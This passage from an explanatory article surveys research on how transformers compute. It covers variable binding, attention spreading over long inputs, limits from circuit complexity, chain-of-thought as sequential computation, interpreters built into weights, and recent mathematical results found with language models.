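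The experiments also do not show that a model can run one branch and skip the other, because both possible answers were already in the prompt as single words and neither branch required any computation. A rule such as "if the number is even, halve it, otherwise triple it" would be a harder test, because a researcher could check whether the model also computed the result of the branch that did not apply.

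### Variables as parts of a vector

In a conventional computer, a variable is a name for a place in memory, and a program can read any value stored there. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer to do something similar. Each of their programs has 17 lines, of which 16 assign values and the last asks for one. Here is a shorter program of the same kind:

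```
b=8
m=3
q=b
z=q
#z:
```

The answer is 8, because `z` refers to `q`, which refers to `b`. The line `m=3` is a distraction. In the actual programs, the model had to follow chains of one to four assignments. It could not just pick the longest chain, because some of the distracting chains were long too.

The model had 12 layers and 37.8 million weights, and it learned in three phases. For the first 800 training steps it learned only that the answer is a digit, which gave an accuracy of about 12%. Accuracy then jumped to 56% as the model began to answer with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut worked well because long chains tend to start near the top of a program. Accuracy later rose above 99%, regardless of how long the chain was or which line contained the answer.

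To see how the finished model does this, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain and traced the change through the network by activation patching. In the program above, they would change the 8, and the information would appear first at the 8, then at the `b` in `q=b`, then at the `q` in `z=q`, and finally at the question. Attention heads in layers 6 and 7 carry it through the first step, and heads in layers 7 to 9 carry it through the next ones. One head in layer 8 takes part in both the second and third steps, so the model does not use an entirely separate mechanism for each step.

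At each of these positions, the vector contains both a variable's name and its value. Twenty-six directions identify the letter used as the name, and 10 identify the number stored as the value. Exchanging only the value directions between two programs succeeded in 92% of cases, and exchanging only the name directions succeeded in 87%. This is the closest counterpart to a memory cell in these experiments, because a later position can search for a name and retrieve the value stored with it.

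Wu and colleagues conclude from probes that their model tracks mainly the information it needs to answer the question, whereas an ordinary interpreter would keep the current value of every variable. Their account of the longest chains is incomplete, because the patching signal faded partway through chains of four assignments even though the model answered them correctly.

The finished model still uses the early shortcut. When the answer is on the first line, the first layer sends that number straight to the end of the program, and the general mechanism overrides it only when the first line is wrong. In the small networks that learned modular addition, by contrast, the rule replaced the stored answers. A model can therefore contain a general procedure without using it for every input, so tests on easy programs could miss it.

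### Names and places in large language models

The same problem arises when large language models process ordinary text. To answer "What does Tim love?" after a list of people and their favourite foods, a model has to connect each food to the right person. Wu and colleagues cite Feng and Steinhardt, who found that sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA models attach matching vectors to a thing and its attribute. The vectors still worked when the researchers moved them from one task to another.

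Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested how models find the right item in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They compared three possibilities. The model could look for the fourth pair in the list, for whatever belongs to Tim, or for a particular word, using a pointer it has already found. Normally all three lead to the same answer. The researchers made them disagree by patching the last token's activation from one prompt into another:

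| Place in the list | Original prompt | Prompt that supplies the activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The model should answer "jam" if the inserted activation means "second pair", "ale" if it means "Ann", and "pie" if it is a pointer to the word "pie".

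Some questions require the pointer because attention carries information only forwards. In "Tim loves tea", the position of "Tim" cannot contain anything about tea, so to answer "Who loves tea?", the model cannot search the names for one marked with tea. It has to start from "tea", where information about Tim is available, and get a pointer back to the name.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also checked that this signal is a pointer to the answer and not the answer itself. They took the activation from a second prompt, whose answer, "cod", did not occur in the original prompt, and inserted it into the model's run on the original. The model did not answer "cod", presumably because the pointer had nothing to point to. The same kind of patch did produce "cod" one layer later, after the model had retrieved the word.

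Models used all three methods, in proportions that depended on the length of the list. Earlier studies with two or three pairs had found that models mostly use position in the list. With 20 groups of items, the positional method worked well only near the beginning and the end. In the middle it accounted for about 20% of the model's behaviour, and many of the remaining answers came from neighbouring groups, as if the model could locate the right group only roughly.

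The researchers summed up the mixture in a formula for the score of the item in group $i$:

$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N(i\mid i_P,\sigma^2)+w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf 1[i=i_L]+w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf 1[i=i_R]$$

The first term is a bell curve centered on position $i_P$, and the curve is wider when $i_P$ is in the middle of the list. The other two terms add a fixed amount to the group that contains the name, $i_L$, and to the group that the pointer selects, $i_R$. For Gemma 2 2B, the formula's predicted probabilities had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that used only an exact position scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from treating all groups as equally likely.

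A program's dictionary returns the entry for a name no matter how many others it holds. These models instead combine a blurred signal for place with two sharper signals, and the balance changes as the text grows. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted up to 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the signal from the name weakened and the signal for place became more blurred, especially in the first half of the text. They suggest this may be one reason models often overlook information in the middle of long prompts.

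### Why attention spreads out

Longer inputs also dilute attention, as the earlier example of copying a string showed. Suppose a head assigns scores to $n$ positions, and the highest score exceeds the lowest by $d$. The share of the position with the highest score is

$$a_{\max}=\frac{e^{s_{\max}}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}\le\frac{e^{s_{\max}}}{n\,e^{s_{\min}}}=\frac{e^{d}}{n}$$

The inequality holds because each of the $n$ terms in the sum is at least $e^{s_{\min}}$. If $d$ stays the same while the input grows, the largest possible share falls towards zero.

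Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, measured this spread on a file of about 4,000 tokens of code. Across the heads of Gemma 2B, it averaged 5.69. Since $e^{5.69}\approx 296$, no position could get more than

$$\frac{296}{4{,}000}\approx 7.4\%$$

of the attention of a head with that spread. At 100,000 tokens, the limit would be about 0.3%. Such a head can still compute an average or detect the general topic, because many tokens contribute to those. It cannot retrieve one particular token and ignore the rest.

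But the average spread is a poor guide to the heads that matter for retrieval. The largest spread in Gemma 2B was 14.78, and $e^{14.78}$ is about 2.6 million, so the bound does not restrict that head until the input exceeds 2.6 million tokens. In Gemma 7B, the largest spread was 32.74, which is enough for any realistic input. Attention can therefore stay sharp over long texts if a few heads have large enough spreads, although a large spread does not guarantee this when many positions have high scores.

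Veličković and colleagues proved that attention in every head of a transformer must eventually spread out as the input gets longer, if the vocabulary is finite, the layers are continuous functions, the softmax temperature is above zero, and each head attends to the whole input. The finite vocabulary and continuous layers keep the scores within fixed limits, so $d$ cannot grow forever. The input length at which this spreading matters depends on the weights.

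In a small network with one attention head, it mattered early. The network was trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16, then tested on larger sets.

| Number of items | 16 | 128 | 1,024 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 98.6 | 89.7 | 53.8 | 12.4 |
| With adjusted temperature (%) | 98.6 | 89.9 | 57.7 | 14.0 |

The second row shows the results of lowering the temperature whenever attention was too spread out, which amplifies the differences between scores. This helped only a little, because on large sets the highest score often goes to the wrong item, and sharper attention then makes the mistake worse. A program that compares items one by one would give the right answer for sets of any size.

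### Small changes in a long prompt

If a single token can get only a small share of the attention, changing a few tokens in a long prompt should have little effect. By the same reasoning as above, $k$ tokens together get at most $k\,e^d/n$. For a head with a spread of 5.69, ten tokens out of 100,000 get at most 3% of the attention.

Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, turned this into a theorem about whole transformers. Take two prompts, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with the same length $n$ and the same last token. For every tolerance $\varepsilon>0$ there is a share $\delta>0$ such that

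$$\frac{\text{number of positions where }\alpha\text{ and }\beta\text{ differ}}{n}\le\delta\quad\Rightarrow\quad |p(t\mid\alpha)-p(t\mid\beta)|\le\varepsilon$$

for every possible next token $t$. The share $\delta$ depends on the model and the tolerance but not on the length of the prompts.

The main difficulty in the proof is that early positions can attend to only a few tokens, so changing the first token may greatly alter the next few vectors. But these positions are a small share of a long prompt, and later positions average over many more tokens. Pasten and colleagues show that if most vectors and the last one change little before a layer, the same is true after it. Repeating the argument for every layer proves the theorem.

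The theorem has a surprising consequence for very simple patterns. One sequence consists only of zeros. Another contains ones that become ever rarer, because each gap is one zero longer than the one before:

$$1\,0\,1\,0\,0\,1\,0\,0\,0\,1\,0\,0\,0\,0\,1\dots$$

The first 10,000 digits of this sequence contain about 140 ones, or 1.4%, and the first million contain about 1,400, or 0.14%. The share of positions where the two sequences differ falls towards zero, but there are infinitely many such positions.

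Suppose a model has learned the sequence of zeros and, after every long run of them, gives 0 a probability of at least 0.6. The theorem then provides a $\delta$ such that no probability changes by more than 0.05 when the share of digits that differ is below $\delta$. Once the 1s in the other sequence are rarer than that, the model gives 0 a probability of at least 0.55 whenever the prompt ends in 0. Each 1 follows a 0, so the model gets every later 1 wrong, which means that a single model can learn either sequence but not both.

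Pasten and colleagues call this isolation, because every sequence a model has learned is surrounded by similar sequences that it cannot learn. For the same reason, no such model can learn all repeating patterns. A model can learn any finite collection of them, but once it has learned the sequence of all zeros, it fails on patterns in which a one comes only after a very long run of zeros. A short program with a counter could produce all of these sequences.

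Here, "learned" means that from some prompt length onward, the model always gives the right token a higher probability than any other, by a margin that doesn't shrink as the prompt grows. The theorem also requires continuous layers and position signals that stay within fixed limits, as the common sinusoidal and rotary ones do. Mixture-of-experts models may not meet the continuity requirement, since a tiny change in a vector can send a token to different weights.

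### Does this matter at ordinary lengths?

The theorem doesn't give a value for $\delta$, which could be so small that it has no effect within a model's context window. Pasten and colleagues therefore tested real models. They first used sequences of 190 zeros, with some changed to ones at random. When only one zero was changed, all the models still predicted 0 for all 100 variants. This fits the theorem, but 0 is also a reasonable guess after a sequence of almost all zeros.

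Their test with Python code is closer to practical use. They took 100 functions and made a second version of each with a syntax error in one token, such as "for" in place of an equals sign. They asked models whether each version would compile. Llama 3 8B changed its answer in only 21% of cases, and Microsoft's Phi-4 never did. OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, both from the first half of 2025, did better but still failed to change their answer at least 20% of the time.

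Continuity may contribute to these failures, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of a lack of skill. Larger Gemma 3 models did better than smaller ones on the same prompts.

In a third test, models had to continue repeating patterns, such as nine zeros followed by a one. Llama 2 7B could do this only up to a certain pattern length, which was longer when the prompt contained more repetitions. Most of the other models also had a limit, but Pasten and colleagues mention exceptions, including Gemma 2B. The theorem predicts such a limit, but a model that is bad at counting would fail in a similar way.

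### Ways around the limits

Each assumption is also a possible way out. One is to multiply the attention scores by the logarithm of the input length. If the right position scores 2 more than all the others, its normal share among 100,000 positions is less than 0.01%. After the multiplication, its weight relative to each of the others is

$$e^{2\ln n}=n^2$$

and its share is about $1-1/n$, or 99.999%. When Pasten and colleagues made this change in existing models, the models became much more sensitive to single digits in the sequence of zeros.

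Position signals that grow without limit also work. Yang and colleagues describe a lookup in which position $j$ gets the score $2qj-j^2$ when the model wants to read position $q$. This equals $q^2-(q-j)^2$, so the right position scores 1 more than its neighbours and 4 more than the positions next to those. Its share of the attention never falls below about 56%, however long the input is, and multiplying the scores by 10 raises this to 99.99%. But at position 100,000 the $j^2$ term is 10 billion, and 16-bit numbers are too coarse to distinguish that from the values at neighbouring positions.

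Normalisation offers another way around this limit. Transformers regularly divide a vector by a measure of its spread, and developers add a small constant to the divisor to prevent division by zero. Without that constant, the division can enlarge even a tiny difference to full size. Pasten and colleagues cite a construction by Chiang and Cholak that uses this to compute whether a string contains an odd number of ones, an answer that changes whenever any one digit is flipped.

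Veličković and colleagues favour research into other kinds of attention, including attention that selects a single position or covers only nearby text. Selecting a single position makes training harder, and attention limited to nearby text cannot reach distant information directly. When they fine-tuned Gemma 2B to carry out 30 standard algorithms, it did better on nearly all of them with their adjusted temperature than with ordinary softmax.

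A model can also write out intermediate steps, but a fixed number of them does not help, because each step is equivalent to adding more layers, and the theorem covers any fixed number of layers. The number of steps has to grow with the input, as in the loops in the next section.

The last option is to accept uncertainty by letting the margin shrink as the prompt grows. A model could then give the right digit a probability of 0.501 and the wrong one 0.499. It would be correct if it always chose the more probable digit, but wrong almost half the time if it sampled from the probabilities, as chat assistants usually do. For any fixed maximum length, large enough weights can keep the margin wide, so neither theorem rules out exact conditionals or lookups within a given context window. But the theorems imply that weights large enough for 1,000 tokens may not be large enough for a million.

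## Loops, and computation through written steps

A program can repeat a step until a condition holds, so the number of repetitions can depend on the input. But a transformer runs through its layers once per forward pass, whatever the prompt. To repeat a step more often than its layers allow, it has to write out intermediate results as tokens and run again with those tokens in its input.

### A fixed number of layers

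Take a number, square it, keep the remainder after dividing by $N$, and do the same with the result:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t^2\bmod N$$

Starting from 2 and repeatedly squaring modulo $N=77$ gives 4, 16, 25 and 9. Each result requires the one before it, and for large $N$ researchers believe there is no general shortcut unless the factors of $N$ are known. A thousand squarings would therefore take about a thousand steps in sequence.

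Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so it can take at most 64 attention and feed-forward steps in a row. One layer might do several squarings of small numbers, for example with a stored table, but any fixed network fails once the number of repetitions is large enough. A longer prompt doesn't allow more steps in a row, because the tenth layer at one position can read what the ninth layer produced at earlier positions, but not what the twentieth produced there.

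Many tasks that programmers write as loops can be done in fewer steps. A program may add 1,000 numbers one by one, but an attention head can average them all at once, and multiplying the average by 1,000 gives the sum.

### Threshold circuits and five cups

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that one forward pass can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, assuming that the precision of the network's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve it for inputs of every length. The circuits' gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input length $n$, for instance in proportion to $n^3$.

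The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a small circuit. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that these circuits include majority gates because attention averages over many positions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that if the precision stays fixed as the input grows, the network can't even compute every function in TC⁰.

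TC⁰ still includes dividing long numbers and multiplying many numbers together, as Sah (2026) notes in *A CPU Inside an LLM*. This bound therefore does not explain a model's mistakes in long multiplication.

Tracking the order of five cups in a row through a list of swaps is probably outside TC⁰. For example, swapping places 1 and 3, then 2 and 5, then 3 and 4 turns ABCDE into CEDAB. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) explains that combining rearrangements of five items is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, a class whose circuits can grow in depth with the logarithm of the input length. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, as most researchers expect, no transformer can solve the task in one pass for lists of every length. With four cups, the problem is in TC⁰.

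Nobody has proved that the two classes differ. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed it as an open question whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

The bound also matters only for very long inputs. We can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,000 swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. A 32-layer model that used one layer per round could handle more than four billion swaps. If a 32-layer model loses track after 50 swaps, it is limited by what it has learned rather than by its depth.

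### Writing the state down

The proof by Merrill and Sabharwal does not cover a model that reads its own output. Such a model can write the order of the cups after every swap: ABCDE, CBADE, CEADB, CEDAB. Each new order depends only on the previous order and the next swap, so one or two layers are enough for any number of swaps.

A written token carries a result from the last layer back to the first, which nothing inside a single pass can do. A token in Llama 3.1 holds at most about 17 bits, though, while the vector it came from has thousands of numbers, so the model has to spread anything complicated over many tokens.

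Li and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer with $T$ written steps can compute whatever a circuit with $T$ gates can. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect results on how what a transformer can compute depends on the number of tokens it writes before answering. These results rely on somewhat different assumptions about attention, and all the results below except the last assume logarithmic precision.

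| Tokens written for an input of length $n$ | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to $n$ | Everything computable in linear time, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

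### Running an ordinary program

Most of these proofs simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. To fetch a number from far away, it must move along the tape cell by cell. Ordinary programs can access any memory address directly, so simulating them this way can turn $t$ program steps into about $t^2$ written tokens.

Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) removed most of this cost in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, a paper from June 2026. Their transformer writes an entry whenever the program changes a value in memory. It also records which line of the program comes next. Here is a counter with a loop:

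```
1: r = r + 1
2: if r < 10 go to 1, otherwise go to 3
3: halt
```

If `r` starts at 7, the model proceeds as follows.

| Step | What the model reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | line 1, r = 7 | r = 8, line 2 |
| 2 | line 2, r = 8 | line 1 |
| 3 | line 1, r = 8 | r = 9, line 2 |
| 4 | line 2, r = 9 | line 1 |
| 5 | line 1, r = 9 | r = 10, line 2 |
| 6 | line 2, r = 10 | line 3 |
| 7 | line 3 | halt |

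Entries never change once the model has written them. By step 5 the text contains `r = 7`, `r = 8` and `r = 9`, and attention selects the most recent one. The feed-forward layers then compute the new value and the next line. With four-bit numbers, each entry takes 11 tokens: a marker, two separators, four bits for the address and four for the value. The first step writes two entries and an end marker, for a total of 23 tokens.

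The branch in line 2 only determines which line number the model writes, so the model never carries out the lines it skips. The two-neuron gate in the previous section, by contrast, had to compute both alternatives before suppressing one.

For programs without multiplication or division, the number of tokens per program step grows only with the number of bits in a memory address. Sorting a million items takes about 20 million program steps and addresses of about 25 bits. Ignoring constant factors, that comes to 500 million tokens, compared with up to 400 trillion using a Turing machine. Programs that multiply need up to 25 times as many tokens.

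The proof covers three modified transformers:

- One has vectors that get slightly longer as the computation gets longer.
- One has a fixed size but hands a vector to the next pass along with each token.
- One has a fixed size and an extra recurrent layer, which passes information from each position to the next.

Whether a plain transformer of fixed size can match them is still an open question. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) simulate a Turing machine using about one token per step, but the number of layers their network needs grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps.

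Some algorithms suit attention especially well. Dijkstra's method for finding shortest routes repeatedly picks the nearest unvisited place, which a conventional program has to search for. In *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree*, Dutta, Chakrabarty and Das (2026) built by hand a two-layer transformer that finds this place with a single attention operation. The transformer needs $n-1$ written steps for a map with $n$ places.

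None of these results shows that training would find such weights, which Li and colleagues (2026) list among the limits of their work.

### Computers built into weights

A transformer can also loop without writing text. In a looped transformer, the vectors from the last layer go straight back into the first, and the same weights process them again. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, cited in the previous section for its jump instruction, uses this loop to build a whole computer. The input contains both the program and its memory, like a punch card. Each pass through the layers carries out an instruction and updates the input, including a counter for the current line.

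*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes networks that can replace written steps with repeated passes through their own layers. Both methods compute sequentially, but only written steps leave a record that people can read.

In March 2026, the company Percepta presented a transformer that runs programs by writing out their steps. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes the transformer, which has seven layers and whose weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language into which programmers can translate C code. The program is part of the input. To compute 3 + 5, the transformer puts 3 on a stack, puts 5 on top, replaces both with 8, and outputs 8.

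To track the stack's height, the transformer records each change, such as +1, +1 and −1. An attention head that gives these three entries equal weight returns their average, 1/3, and multiplying by the number of entries gives the height, 1. To fetch a value from address $i$, the transformer uses the quadratic score from the previous section, $2ij-j^2$, which is highest at $j=i$.

This score needs only two numbers per key, $(2j,\,-j^2)$, so each key is a point in a plane. The best match is the point furthest in a given direction, which can be found with fast geometric methods. Among a million stored entries, the search takes on the order of 20 comparisons instead of a million. Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor and a correct solution to a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes. At 30,000 tokens per second, a three-minute run would generate 5.4 million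 tokens.

Percepta published its article without code or weights. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (@austegard.com) describes an independent rebuild that an AI system programmed in a day and a half from the article alone. The rebuild has 12 instructions and 964 weights set by calculation. On every test program, including ones with loops and branches, its output matched a conventional interpreter's token for token. The tests also confirmed the speed-up in lookups, which were 35 times faster at 50,000 entries. They did not cover WebAssembly, the Sudoku solver or runs of millions of steps.

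In both systems, attention selects only the best match, which avoids the spreading described in the previous section. Neither system can hold a conversation. Sah classes Percepta's system as a dedicated machine rather than a general language model, so it is evidence about what the architecture can do, but not about what happens inside ChatGPT or Claude.

### What training finds

The rebuild's developers also trained the same kind of interpreter by gradient descent. At first it produced no perfect traces. After they ordered the training material from easy to hard, it got 39 of 50 traces completely right. It had learned to fetch both numbers from the stack but not to add them reliably, whereas the version with calculated weights made no mistakes on its tests.

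Sah compared the two approaches in real language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. Sah extended the models' vectors and placed hand-designed circuits for addition, subtraction and multiplication in the new part. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on arithmetic with numbers of up to six digits.

| Model | Fine-tuned on 12,800 examples | With built-in circuits |
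|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.2 3B | 42.2 | 99.17 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 61.7 | 100.00 |

The circuits add fewer than 2.5 million nonzero weights to each model. A language model evidently has room for exact arithmetic, but training doesn't produce it by default. The fine-tuning lasted only 400 steps, however, so more training might narrow the gap.

Transformers learn better when they can write intermediate steps. Li and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on repeated squaring, composing permutations and evaluating logic circuits. The models needed only a few layers when they could write out steps, but otherwise needed many layers or failed altogether.

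Long procedures also require very low error rates. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and errors are independent and never corrected, it completes $T$ steps with probability $p^T$. At 99.9% per step, the chance of completing 1,000 steps is 37%. An even chance of completing 5.4 million steps requires an error rate of about one in 8 million. A conventional interpreter easily achieves this, and so does an exact circuit if its rounding errors stay small.

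In March 2026, Tzamos cited low scores on Sudoku-Bench, a set of Sudoku puzzles, as evidence that language models without tools were still poor at such tasks. But the formula underestimates models that check their work. A model that notices a mistake can correct it, and a system that makes many attempts needs only one to succeed if it can recognise a correct result.

### Results that no training text contained

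A recent mathematical result tests the lookup description. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement of points in a plane has many more pairs exactly one unit apart than a suitably scaled grid. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the conjecture and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

The second case is the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps defined by polynomials. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has an inverse that is also defined by polynomials. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions.

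Before these discoveries, both problems were open, so a system that retrieved stored answers would have had no disproof to return. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. One can verify it by multiplying out the determinant and checking that two different points have the same image. There were far more candidates than anyone could try, so finding it required some way of choosing among them.

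One reply is that the models may have recombined stored methods. Chollet's account of language models allows for this by making an exception for models that work inside a search process. The reply is plausible, because most new proofs, including those by people, combine known techniques. But anyone who gives it has to drop the claim that models look up whole answers. If a proof has 100 steps and each could be any of 1,000 known moves, there are $10^{300}$ possible sequences, so a list of moves is of little use without a good method for choosing among them.

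The reply may still be right about the individual steps. A Turing machine is itself a short lookup table combined with a loop and a memory. Three entries are enough to add 1 to a binary number of any length, starting from the last digit:

| Digit read | Digit written | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Move left and repeat |
| 0 | 1 | Stop |
| Blank | 1 | Stop |

The machine turns 111 into 1000 although its table contains neither number. Similarly, a language model could produce a new proof even if each forward pass did little more than match the current situation to a familiar one. It could also apply general rules in each pass, or do both. Researchers cannot tell which from the finished proofs. If a system could run code, part of the computation took place outside the network. To find out how a model chose a particular step, researchers would have to intervene on its activations, but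 current methods mostly explain one token at a time.
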